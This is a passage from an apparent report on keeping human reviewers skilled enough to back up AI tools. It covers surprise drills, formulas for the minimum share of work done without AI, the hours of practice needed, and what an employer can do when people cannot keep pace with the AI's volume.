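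The staff should know that surprise tests happen, but not when. Most drills can still be announced, since their main purpose is practice. If the same people score 72 percent in announced drills and 60 percent in surprise tests, the company should use the 60 percent score to calculate its practice interval.

### The cost in output

Time spent on practice is time without the AI, and some models suggest that people need a great deal of it. *The Institutional Window* (2026) uses the same formula as Singh and colleagues for the smallest share of cases that people must work on to keep their skill steady:

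minimum share = γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

Here γ is the rate at which people lose skill on cases they leave to the AI, φ is the rate at which they learn, and π is the chance that the AI fails. As π falls, the minimum share rises towards 100 percent. The paper's figures are 75 percent for software development and auditing, 76 percent for legal research, 81 percent for social work and 92 percent for radiology. An employer that followed them would lose most of the AI's time savings.

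These minimums are so high mainly because the formula assumes that people learn only from the AI's failures in their ordinary work. A drill can present failures much more often. If the AI fails on 1 percent of changes, an engineer would have to work through about 3,000 changes to see as many failures as there are planted faults in one three-hour test. *The Institutional Window* also considers that people may learn something from checking correct AI output. If the AI failed on 5 percent of scans, and checking a correct result taught a radiologist half as much as a failure did, the same formula would give a minimum of 52 percent instead of 92 percent.

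Park and colleagues also model practice as a fixed share of ordinary work. On their capability scale from 0 to 1, doing 10 percent of tasks without AI raises people to 0.22, and doing 40 percent, or two days a week, raises them to only 0.53. The model's forgetting rates are too weakly supported to justify losing that much output, and the simulation does not include drills designed to teach.

In the worked example, 156 sessions of three hours come to 468 hours a year. If someone also spends a week preparing each round of cases, the total is about 730 hours, or less than 2 percent of the working time of 24 people. Nobody has shown that so little practice keeps reviewers ready, but the company would find out from its own drill scores and could add sessions if the scores fell.

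### When people can't keep up with the AI

The AI tool in the example reviews 600 changes a day. Twenty-four engineers who can each review ten a day would get through 240, or 120 if every change needs two reviewers. In the two-reviewer case they would have to work five times as fast to match the tool, and practice won't make them that fast. The gap will probably grow as companies rely on AI to write more software.

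The company can still use people as a backup if most of the work can wait. It then needs a rule for deciding which changes are urgent, and engineers should practice applying that rule during drills, because reviewing ten changes perfectly doesn't help much if a security fix is still in the queue.

Some work can't wait, such as screening card payments for fraud while the customer stands at the till. If people can handle only a small fraction of it, the employer needs another kind of backup. Gan and Gan mention a second checking system and suspending the service as alternatives to human skill. A second system helps only if it keeps working when the first fails, so two tools that run on the same AI model may offer little protection.

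The work may also be too hard for people to check in the time available, however recently they have practised. The test at the end of training will show whether it is. If engineers straight out of the course catch 55 percent of the faults and the floor is 65 percent, no practice interval will be short enough. The company then has to improve the training, give reviewers more time or smaller changes to review, or stop counting on them as the backup.
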